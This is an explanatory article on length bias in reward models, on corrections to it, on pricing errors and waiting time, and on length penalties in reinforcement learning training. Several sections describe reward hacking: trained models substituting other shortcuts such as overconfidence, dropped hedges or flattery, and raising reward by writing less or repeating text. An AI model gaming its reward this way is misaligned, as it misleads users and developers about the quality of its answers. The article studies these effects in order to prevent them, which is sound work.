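The crudest version subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the expected score from other responses of about the same length, so the relationship between length and score doesn't have to be a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small extra model to learn the relationship, which can also be a curve.

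In an invented example, a developer scores thousands of responses and finds that the expected score is 2.0 plus one point for every 100 words. One user asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice, and gets a short, complete answer and a padded one. Another asks how to move a website to a new host, and gets a short answer that leaves out two steps and a long one that includes every step.

| Prompt | Answer | Words | Score | Expected at that length | Corrected score |
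|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Complete | 60 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Rice | Padded | 260 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Website | Two steps missing | 60 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Website | Complete | 260 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

Before the correction, the long answer scores higher on both prompts, which is right for the website and wrong for the rice. Afterwards the short answer scores higher on both, so the rice ranking is now right but the website ranking is wrong. No single deduction rate works for both prompts, because the rice answers change places only if the developer deducts more than 0.8 points per 100 words, and the website answers stay in the right order only if the deduction is below 0.75.

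The last group of methods changes the reward model's internal workings. Fein and colleagues feed a reward model padded and concise versions of the same correct answers, and record the list of numbers (h) that represents each one just before the final score. The average difference between the two kinds gives a direction (p, scaled to length 1) that stands for verbosity. They then remove that component from every response:

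h without verbosity = h − (p · h) p

In their mathematics test, this reduced the bias in both the older model that rewarded padding and the newer ones that penalised it, without lowering accuracy on concise answers. A per-word deduction couldn't do that unless someone first worked out whether to subtract or add points for each model.

Liu and colleagues edit only the reward model's final layer. They estimate a direction for each of seven features, including length, formatting and confidence. They then reduce the layer's reliance on each direction as far as they can while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary votes within a set limit. For each new set of prompts, the method picks the features that influence the scores most. Agreement with voters on the 1,000 Arena pairs rose from 33% to 51%. Qwen3-4B trained with the edited reward model wrote responses of 285 words rather than 331, with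 a higher quality rating (4.53 rather than 4.29). With a small Llama model, responses were 27 words shorter and the quality rating was almost the same. But the Arena set contains no pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, so it can't show whether agreement fell on such pairs.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did check both kinds of pair. Their method finds the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with length and four other surface features, less than 2% of the total, and fixes them at their median values. They compared it with the two kinds of subtraction on FsfairX, a reward model with a marked length bias:

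| Correction to FsfairX | Accuracy where the longer response is better | Accuracy where the shorter response is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Fixed deduction per character | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| Deduction of the score expected at that length | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 95.3% | 78.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids a trade-off, as they stress, but it leaves nearly all of the bias in place on these pairs. Both subtractions lost less than 2 points on one side and gained 7 to 8 on the other, which looks worthwhile.

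The conclusion can change again after training, depending on which win rate a developer trusts. The researchers used each version of FsfairX to choose training examples for a Llama model, then tested the trained model on AlpacaEval. With the fixed deduction, the model's answers were about a fifth shorter. Its ordinary win rate was lower than with the uncorrected reward model (46.9% versus 49.7%), but its length-controlled win rate was higher (44.0% versus 37.8%).

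### When the correction takes away too much

Bu and colleagues measured the effects of a length correction that treats all prompts alike. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human votes on answers to general questions, and divided the test pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or shorter answer. They then used each reward model to train an assistant whose responses had averaged 198 tokens before this training.

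| Reward model | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy | Average response after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19% | 64% | 62.2% | 261 tokens |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | 59.1% | 125 tokens |
| Length head discarded | 45% | 39% | 57.9% | 206 tokens |
| Length weighted by prompt | 30% | 47% | 63.2% | 228 tokens |

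Both standard corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer answer had won, and overall accuracy fell. Balancing the data also made the assistant's answers much shorter than they were before any of this training. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred this assistant's answers in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected version's in 45%.

In the last row, Bu and colleagues keep the length head but add a third head, which uses the prompt to set how much the length score counts. The reward model can then favor longer answers when a user asks for a simple explanation of a hard subject, but not when a question has a one-line answer. In the rice and website example, the deduction would differ for each prompt. The resulting assistant beat the uncorrected version in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%. The gain in the reward model's accuracy didn't carry over to other base models, though.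 With Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 63.3%, against 64.5% without any correction, and with Vicuna-13B the adaptive version was also slightly behind.

Some of the new errors may not be errors. Bu and colleagues count a reward model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the vote. If some people chose a longer answer only because it looked thorough, a corrected model that disagrees with them may be right. The comparisons by GPT-4o don't settle this, because language models used as judges often favour length too. GPT-4.1-Mini was one of the five models that leaned towards verbose answers in Ghate and colleagues' tests. To find out which errors are real, someone has to check the answers directly.

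A correction can also remove the correlation between score and length across all responses but create a new bias among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested Huang and colleagues' method on five reward models. When they pooled all the responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the method worked as intended, reducing the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models all ended up scoring longer responses lower. In three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one.

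The correlation between length and score across all prompts can differ from the correlation within a single prompt because prompts differ. Requests for essays get long answers, and if those answers also tend to score well for other reasons, a curve fitted across all prompts will overstate how much length adds within any one of them. On school mathematics, the curve understated the effect of length, and all five models still scored longer answers higher after the correction. In one case, using a corrected model to pick the best of several sampled answers lowered accuracy on those problems by 3.6 points.

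### When another shortcut takes its place

Even when the correction is the right size and extra length no longer raises the score, training still pushes the assistant towards whatever else does, and some of that may be as superficial as length was. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They showed this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model with a token penalty of 0, 0.04 or 0.08, using four random seeds for each. As the penalty rose, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The penalty had worked by those two measures, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open-answer factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less well whether it was right. In the runs without a penalty,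 confidence and accuracy didn't change during training, so the penalty caused the change.

A likely reason for the higher confidence is that hedging adds words, which a length penalty discourages. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" also tend to lower the reward model's score. Fein and colleagues found that adding this kind of phrase to correct answers cut reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Dropping hedges doesn't explain why factual accuracy fell so far, and the experiment involved only one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

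A penalty on length could also favour flattery, because it takes longer to explain to someone why they were wrong than to agree with them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly, and it fell in Liu and colleagues' training runs, where the edited reward model relied less on several features at once. Substitution doesn't follow every correction, but developers need to check for it.

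Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing responses, but a trained assistant writes new ones, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't tell a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection using any score computed on the fixed set, even one that includes the true quality of every response. In their proof, the same correction to the same reward model, tested on the same set, can succeed or fail depending only on which assistant the developer starts from.

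Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without creating another. Twelve reported an improvement after training or selection, but they didn't track enough other features to rule out that a new bias had replaced the old one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each corrected reward model on at least two different starting assistants and measuring changes in the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of their responses.

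### A test with three kinds of pair

Average accuracy can hide a change in a reward model's bias. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses, Huang and colleagues' method left FsfairX's overall accuracy at 71.3%, but in effect replaced a bias toward longer, more elaborately formatted responses with a bias toward plainer ones. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the better response was the longer and more elaborately formatted one, and rose from 50% to 80% when it was the plainer one.

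A developer can avoid this by building three sets of pairs and reporting each separately:

| Pair | How to build it | What a good reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer better | Remove a necessary step, caveat or piece of evidence from a complete answer | Scores the longer answer higher |
| Longer answer worse | Set a short correct answer against a longer one with an error | Scores the shorter answer higher |
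| Equal content | Pad a good answer without adding information | Scores the two about equally, or the shorter one slightly higher |

In the first two sets, someone should check the answers for accuracy and completeness, since votes may contain the bias that the test is meant to find. Votes suit the equal-content pairs because both answers contain the same information, so the votes show how much people like or dislike length for its own sake. The expected-cost formula slightly favors the shorter answer because it takes less time to read, but some readers may find a slower explanation easier to follow and vote for the longer one.

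The results should also be reported separately for people who have asked for shorter answers, longer answers or neither. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that it is better to group people by such requests than by abstract priorities, and that six conversations are too few to estimate each person's preference separately. The reward model needs to receive the request along with the prompt, or it can't score the same pair differently for different groups. Some of the tests should place the request inside a long user profile, because Ghate and colleagues found that reward models often miss relevant information there.

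Three kinds of pair and three groups give nine results, each needing about 400 independent pairs for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The developer should then train an assistant briefly with the corrected reward model and check its new answers for errors, overconfidence and flattery as well as length. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the 15-point fall on open questions.

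## Putting mistakes, seconds and tokens on one scale

Once a reward model no longer over-rewards length, a developer can set a penalty for time and tokens. The right penalty depends on how many seconds and how many tokens a correct answer is worth. The expected-cost formula takes these exchange rates as given, and the engineer's figures of $5 for a mistake and $0.02 for a second were only assumptions.

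The reward uses ratios of these dollar amounts. In the simple training reward, a correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts λ. At 50 tokens a second, each token costs the engineer $0.0004 in waiting time, and at $50 per million tokens it costs another $0.00005 in compute. Dividing the sum by the $5 that a mistake costs her gives λ = 0.00009. An extra 1,000 tokens are then worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 9 percentage points. If a mistake cost her $50, 0.9 points would be enough, so misjudging the cost of a mistake distorts the reward as much as misjudging the value of time.

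### A price for each kind of failure

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give each response a reward in dollars:

reward = −(compute cost + price of latency × seconds + price of error if the answer is wrong + price of abstention if the model declines to answer)

Each price is what the user would pay to avoid one error, one second of waiting or one refusal. The user is the organisation that deploys the model, which isn't always the person asking the question. In the paper's examples, a hospital using a model to take medical notes might lose more than $100 from an error but only $1 from a minute's wait. An online shop's search engine might lose $1 from an error, but even a tenth of a second of delay drives customers away.

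The 0-or-1 reward gives a wrong answer and a refusal the same score, so guessing never scores worse than refusing. The term for abstaining fixes this. Suppose the engineer loses $2 when the assistant refuses to answer and $5 when it gives a wrong answer. Leaving time and compute aside, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 60% likely to be right.

Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Three were reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) and three were not (GPT-4.1 and two Llama models). The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. According to the abstract, they were still the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01, if waiting cost nothing. The detailed results put the threshold at $0.20. Both thresholds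 are very low, since a mistake that makes someone spend five minutes redoing the task costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

Putting a higher price on waiting raises the threshold a lot. When a minute of waiting cost up to $5, the reasoning models were generally the better choice only if a mistake cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold was $100 in the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations automating real work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost so much more than tokens. That is a good argument against saving on compute but a weaker one against saving time, since it was the wait that ruled out the engineer's long answer. All six models have since been superseded, so the thresholds are out of date, but a developer can repeat the calculation with current models.

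The hardest number to find is the price of an error. Zellinger and Thomson work through an example for medical diagnosis, starting from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. From published rates they estimate that a lawsuit follows one diagnosis in 100,000, that two thirds of lawsuits stem from a real error and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong:

price of error = $500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) ≈ $333

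These rates imply that only one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. The other 1,499 add nothing to the $333, however badly they harm the patient. That figure is therefore an estimate of what an error costs the doctor or insurer in court, and one that included the harm to patients could be far higher.

### Dividing the cost by the chance of success

A simpler measure, from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds, so it doesn't require a price for errors. If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs $0.40 on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite, so the paper also lets a human expert take over any problem that the expert can solve more cheaply.

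By this measure, the best model depends heavily on the task. A correct two-digit sum cost about $0.00005 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and $0.019 with OpenAI's o1, nearly 400 times as much. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with the small model and the expert, and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and the expert. These models are out of date, and Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving hard quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

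Cost-of-pass does contain a price for mistakes, though it is easy to miss. A little algebra turns the definition into

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt + chance of failure × cost-of-pass

This is the expected-cost formula with the cost of a mistake set to the cost of starting again. For the engineer, counting her waiting time as well as compute, a correct answer costs about $0.10 in the fast mode, $0.53 in the medium mode and $2.25 in the long one. The fast mode is now the cheapest, whereas the medium mode was cheapest when a mistake cost $5. Cost-of-pass ranks the modes correctly if she can tell at once that an answer is wrong, perhaps because she has a test to run, but not if she first spends an hour on a false lead.

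Zellinger and Thomson object that repeating a question to the same model doesn't reliably produce a correct answer. This is a fair objection to dividing by average accuracy. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has 50% accuracy, but a second attempt won't solve the other half. Erol and colleagues largely avoid this by estimating the chance of success separately for each problem. The more serious limitation is that somebody has to recognise the correct answer, and the measure leaves out the cost of that check.

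### When time runs out all at once

Zellinger and Thomson penalize every second of delay equally. With a deadline, delay doesn't matter until the answer is late, when it may lose all its value. Barazandeh and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated laboratory, where the system rejects a sample if the model's answer comes late. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses a point, and rejecting earns nothing, apart from a tiny handling penalty. They collected a fast answer and a thinking answer from Claude Haiku 5.5 for 1,200 decisions, then worked out which answers would have met each of several deadlines.

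| Deadline | Thinking answers on time | Points per 1,000 decisions, fast | Points per 1,000 decisions, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 45% | 48.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 s | 70% | 49.3 | 46.1 |
| 6 s | 90% | 50.1 | 123.4 |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 50.1 | 159.7 |
| 60 s | 100% | 50.1 | 160.5 |

Moving the deadline from 4 to 6 seconds adds 77 points to the thinking mode's total, but moving it from 10 to 60 seconds adds less than one, so no fixed penalty per second fits both changes. The ranking at 2.1 seconds is less certain than the rest of the table. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, the thinking mode led there by about as much as it had trailed before, and that difference could be due to chance.

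How much a late answer matters depends on what the system does without it. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if the system accepted the sample whenever an answer was late, thinking mode's deficit at the 2.1-second deadline grew from 25 to 222 points per 1,000 decisions. Time when the model isn't working also counts toward the deadline. In another test, the clock started when the measurement became available, and preparing and spacing out requests took so long that at least 96.5% of answers in each mode missed the 2.1-second deadline.

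On a shared server, the time an answer takes also depends on everyone else's requests. This explains why, in the load test described earlier, the share of thinking answers that were valid and on time at 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The heavier load added 48 seconds to the average thinking answer. Only 8 of those came before the first token, and the other 40 came from slower generation, as the speed of each answer fell from 36 to 17 tokens a second. This gives a rough limit on length:

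longest answer that arrives in time = tokens per second × (deadline − wait for the first token)

Based on the average timings, the limit was about 1,500 tokens under the light load and 600 under the heavy one. The median thinking answer under the heavy load was about 1,260 tokens, which was over that load's limit but within the limit for the light load. The answers without thinking were seven tokens long, and all arrived on time under both loads. A token penalty set on a quiet server could therefore be much too small on a busy one. The test covered only one setup, with requests arriving in bursts, so the size of the effect will differ elsewhere.

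A system with a deadline can also request both modes at once. Barazandeh and colleagues tested a rule that uses the thinking answer if it is valid and on time, otherwise the fast answer, and otherwise the preset rejection. They first applied the rule to recorded answers, with 600 decisions at each of the five deadlines. It beat the better single mode by an average of 7.7 points per 1,000 decisions (95% interval 1.3 to 12.3). Nearly all of the gain came at the 2.1- and 4-second deadlines, and there was none at 10 or 60 seconds.

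In a live test at the two shortest deadlines, the rule's estimated gain was 12.5 points, but the interval ran from −0.8 to 23.3, so the result is inconclusive. The rule cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone, but the calls were so cheap that this hardly counts against it. The live test's costs suggest the second request added about $0.0003 per decision. If the gain of 7.7 points is real, it would cover that cost once a good sample was worth more than about 4 cents. With a larger model the extra cost would be much higher, and on a busy server the additional requests could cause some of the delays the rule is meant to guard against.

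### Paying people to accept a slower computer

Most users of an assistant have no hard deadline, so a developer still needs an ordinary value for their time. The ratings of delayed replies discussed earlier can't be converted into money, so they don't provide one. Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan (2022), in *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, came closer by paying people to let a program slow down their computers. The program capped the processor's speed at 10%, 20% or 30% below normal for 24 hours, then offered the same sum for another day, for up to one or two weeks. Each person received a different offer, and the researchers estimated the daily payment that half of them would accept.

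| Slowdown | Daily payment, real offers | Daily payment, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.27 | $11.31 |
| 20% | $4.07 | $25.26 |
| 30% | $4.43 | $27.32 |

The survey figures, which come from 306 people who only imagined the slowdown, are five to six times as high. A developer who just asked users what a faster assistant was worth could be wrong by a similar factor. Some people may not notice a slowdown. In a third experiment, participants did short tasks in a browser and a word processor while the program secretly slowed one of them, and only about 20% could say which.

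People also varied a lot in how much money they wanted. For a 10% slowdown, one person accepted $0.50 a day and another turned down $2.50. Participants in the third experiment named a median price of $823 for a permanent 30% slowdown, but a minority wanted far more. The samples were small, with 26 to 30 people for each slowdown in the real-offer experiment. Finding enough volunteers took months, and people who let strangers slow down their computers may mind slowdowns less than most people do.

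Turning these payments into a price per second requires a guess at how long people wait for their processors. Someone who normally waits 30 minutes a day would wait 200 seconds longer with a 10% slowdown, which makes the price about 1.1 cents a second. The same assumption gives 0.6 cents a second for the 30% slowdown. If the person normally waits 10 minutes a day, both figures triple. The payments also compensate people for losing speed they already had, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

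### What providers charge for speed

Providers sell the same model at several speeds, so their price lists contain real prices for time. The table gives prices per million output tokens from OpenAI's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Fast mode*, as listed between August and November 2026.

| Model | Batch | Flex | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $25 | $50 | $100 |
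| GPT-5.6 Sol | $10 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $15 | $30 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $12.50 | not listed | $25 | $50 |

Batch jobs run in the background, and OpenAI allows 24 hours for them. Flex requests are slower than standard ones and sometimes fail because no capacity is free. OpenAI called its fast service "priority processing" until July 30, 2026. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic advertises the same speedup for its own fast mode and says the model's abilities don't change.

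The price of a second is the extra charge divided by the time saved. Barazandeh and colleagues measured both for Claude Opus 5.5, using the same 480 laboratory decisions at each speed. At standard speed, the median answer took 4.68 seconds and the average call cost $0.01851. With Anthropic's faster option, the figures were 2.08 seconds and $0.03814:

price per second saved = ($0.03814 − $0.01851) ÷ (4.68 − 2.08) ≈ $0.0075

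This comes to $27 an hour, a little over a third of the engineer's $72, so she should pay for the faster option. The price is rough because it combines an average cost with a median time.

Other steps on the price lists give very different results. The top speed that OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultrafast mode implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* gives no price for the service, but CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, an independent price tracker, lists it at six times the standard rate. For a 1,000-token reply, ignoring the cost of the prompt, the figures are as follows:

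| Step up | Extra cost | Time saved | Price of an hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, batch to standard | $0.025 | Up to about 24 hours | From about $0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard to fast | $0.02 | 11.2 s | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast to Ultrafast | $0.08 | 6.1 s | $47 |

The last two rows use the highest advertised speeds, so an hour saved in practice probably costs more. Someone who sends a job overnight to save $0.025 isn't waiting for it, so their choice doesn't mean they value their time at a tenth of a cent an hour. The same person might pay for the fast mode the next morning, so the value of time depends on the situation as much as on the person.

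Prices also give only upper or lower limits on the value of users' time. A customer who understands the options values an hour at $27 or more if they pay that much to save it, and at less if they decline. The price depends on the provider's costs and spare capacity as well as demand. According to Anthropic's *fast mode* page for its coding tool, fast output cost $150 per million tokens on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but $50 on Opus 4.8. The standard price was $25 for all three, so the surcharge for speed fell by four fifths between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The value of users' time presumably didn't fall that much.

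Whether faster output is worth buying also depends on the deadline. Suppose the laboratory earns a certain sum for accepting a good sample and loses the same sum for accepting a bad one. With a 2.1-second deadline, Barazandeh and colleagues calculate that faster Opus 5.5 output is worth its extra price once that sum exceeds about 12 cents. Their figures for other deadlines imply thresholds of about 7 cents at 4 seconds and $1.09 at 10 seconds, when nearly all the standard-speed answers have arrived anyway. At 2.1 seconds, however, the laboratory shouldn't buy either version of Opus, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking delivered more value than both at a lower cost.

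### Mistakes that the user hasn't discovered

None of these prices shows what a mistake costs. Fast mode runs the same model, so paying for it shows only how much customers mind waiting. Customers who choose a higher effort level do pay for accuracy, but they have to guess how much they will gain. Users notice a wait immediately, but a wrong answer about a tax rule may cost them nothing until an audit two years later, and anyone who never traces the loss back to the answer won't report it. An organisation's own records are incomplete too, because they include only the errors that led to complaints, refunds or lawsuits.

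A developer may not need an exact figure for the cost of a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best model for a range of prices, because the choice often stays the same over much of the range. For the engineer, with compute included, the fast answer is best if a mistake costs less than $2.55, the long answer is best above $31.50, and the medium answer is best in between. A developer who is confident that a failed test costs between $3 and $30 can choose the medium answer without a more precise estimate.

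This works less well when a few mistakes are very expensive. Suppose that a wrong answer would cost $1 for 95 of every 100 people who send a prompt and $1,000 for the other five, and that the accuracies, waits and other prices match the engineer's. The average loss is about $51, so a reward based on the average would favour the long answer for everyone, even though the fast one would be better for 95 of the 100. The prompt may not show which group a person is in, and some of the five may not know when they ask.

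## Choosing a penalty for length and compute in training

The engineer's figures gave a penalty of λ = 0.00009 per token. Subtracting that amount from the reward for every token often works badly in training, because a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward to compare attempts rather than treating it as a sum of money.

A common algorithm for training reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to this number:

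push = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the engineer's assistant makes four attempts at an easy question, all of them correct, using 400, 500, 600 and 900 tokens. With her penalty, the longest attempt earns only 0.045 less reward than the shortest. But dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales these small differences, so the pushes are about +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. They would be the same if the penalty were a hundredth as large. If all four attempts were wrong, the algorithm would push the model just as hard towards the shortest wrong attempt. The size of λ matters only in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail.

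Developers can leave out the division. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a software engineering model from the maker of the Cursor code editor, cites this problem as the reason for doing so. The largest push in the easy group is then 0.027, in line with the penalty. In a group where every attempt fails, the shortest still does best, but only by a small margin.

Developers have also changed the penalty itself. The table shows the rewards for four invented attempts at one prompt under five kinds of penalty. The maximum length is 10,000 tokens, and the penalties for approaching it start at 6,000.

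| Penalty | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 8,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 9,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token price | 0.82 | 0.28 | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| Only near the limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Relative to other attempts | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Near the limit, scaled by solve rate | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Rescaled reward (GR³) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

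### Fixed prices, limits and comparisons

The fixed price is the simple reward used earlier to work out λ:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

With the penalty, a model scores best by stopping once more tokens would cost more than the expected gain in accuracy is worth. At the engineer's price, a correct answer longer than about 11,100 tokens scores below zero, and so below an instant wrong answer. That is right for her, since the wait and the compute would cost more than the $5 she loses from a mistake. In training, though, the same penalty can teach a model to stop trying on a problem that it first solves in 15,000 tokens but might later have learned to solve in 5,000.

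Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, subtracted a length penalty from the reward at several weights. Each time, responses quickly got shorter and task performance got worse. They explain that a subtracted penalty lets the model raise its reward without solving anything. Writing less is also much easier to learn than solving harder problems.

Some developers instead penalize the distance from a target length. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a small model that predicts shoppers' next searches, points out that a model can reach such a target by repeating itself. The model's designers therefore penalize only the tokens above a budget.

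A penalty near the length limit works on a similar principle. The developer chooses a maximum length L and a buffer B:

penalty = (tokens − (L − B)) ÷ B, for answers between L − B and L tokens long

Answers shorter than the limit lose no reward. This form of penalty suits a system with a deadline because it rewards finishing before the limit, but in the example an answer of 300 tokens scores the same as one of 5,900. A lower limit would push the model to shorten its answers to easy questions too, but would reduce its accuracy on hard ones. When Li and colleagues capped a small reasoning model at 4,000 tokens, it scored 86.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 87.2% after ordinary training. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it scored 32.5%, compared with 41.0%.

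A penalty relative to other attempts avoids having to choose a length. The version that the Chinese company Moonshot used for its Kimi k1.5 model adds this number to the reward of a correct answer:

adjustment = 0.5 − (tokens − fewest in the group) ÷ (most in the group − fewest in the group)

A wrong answer gets the same adjustment, capped at zero. The model gains by being shorter than its other attempts at the same prompt, so a prompt that needs 10,000 tokens isn't at a disadvantage against one that needs 100. But the penalty per token depends on how much the attempts differ in length. If they range from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens, those 100 tokens lower the reward as much as 8,000 do in the example. The pressure to be shorter also never ends, because there is always a shortest attempt to reward.

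Li and colleagues found that training collapsed with this form. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* describes a gentler comparison, which sets each prompt's budget near the length of the shorter acceptable answers, never below a fixed minimum, and gives no extra credit to answers that come in under budget.

### Charging less on hard prompts

The attempts in a group also show how hard the prompt is for the current model. If one attempt in eight is correct, the solve rate is 12.5%, and the model probably needs to reason at length. If all eight are correct, it can probably write less without losing accuracy. Three recent methods use the solve rate, s, to adjust the penalty.

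Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, start with the penalty near the limit and multiply it by s for correct answers. Wrong answers get the full penalty, as does any attempt that the limit cuts off. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, compare each attempt's length with the shortest and longest in the group, and multiply the resulting penalty by 1 − cos(πs/2) for right and wrong answers alike. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, adjust only correct answers. Long ones lose reward when the solve rate is above 75% and gain some when it is below 25%:

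| Solve rate | Apriel-Reasoner, correct answers | PACE, all answers | CODA, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.02 | Bonus of up to 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.08 | None |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | None |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.62 | None |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Penalty of up to 0.20 |

Each method multiplies its weight by a different measure of length, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. PACE relaxes the penalty fastest. Its weight is zero when every attempt fails, which removes the incentive to fail quickly.

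The scaling matters most for a correct answer that needs nearly the whole budget. The ordinary penalty reduces its score to about 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from solving the problem. Apriel-Reasoner's version gives it about 0.875 when the solve rate is 12.5%.

Pardinas and colleagues tested this by training the same 15-billion-parameter model with each penalty, using the same data and a limit of 16,000 tokens. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens in the tests, which covered competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

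| Test | Before this training | Fixed penalty near the limit | Penalty scaled by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

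The model trained with the scaled penalty was more accurate than the fixed-penalty model on all four tests. On AIME it scored 6.6 points higher with 2% more tokens, while on GPQA and MMLU-Pro it scored 0.9 and 1.7 points higher with over 25% more tokens. Most of the AIME gain seems to come from the problems that the fixed-penalty model found hardest, where the scaled-penalty model wrote more and raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. On the easiest problems, its correct answers were 6% shorter. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the experiment used a single base model. It also didn't include the same training without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much either penalty shortened the answers.

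Developers still need to choose the strength of the penalty carefully. Wu and colleagues found that a moderate penalty on easy prompts removed redundant text without reducing accuracy during training. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 0.4 made the model noticeably less accurate.

A low solve rate doesn't always mean that more thinking would help. The model may lack a fact it needs, or the answer key may be wrong, and the method will lower the penalty in both cases. Lowering the penalty on hard prompts also may not match the tradeoff users would choose. Solve rates aren't available once the model is in use, so it has to learn to recognize hard prompts from their text.

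### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li and colleagues propose multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

reward = score ÷ (1 + α × tokens ÷ average tokens in the group)

This method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), sets α to 0.33. A correct answer of average length then keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so making it shorter doesn't raise its reward, and every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

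Li and colleagues choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length scores no lower than the group's average, since otherwise training would discourage typical good answers. In a short trial at the start of training, they look for the largest α that meets this condition at least 99.9% of the time. With α = 1, responses were much shorter but performance improved less.

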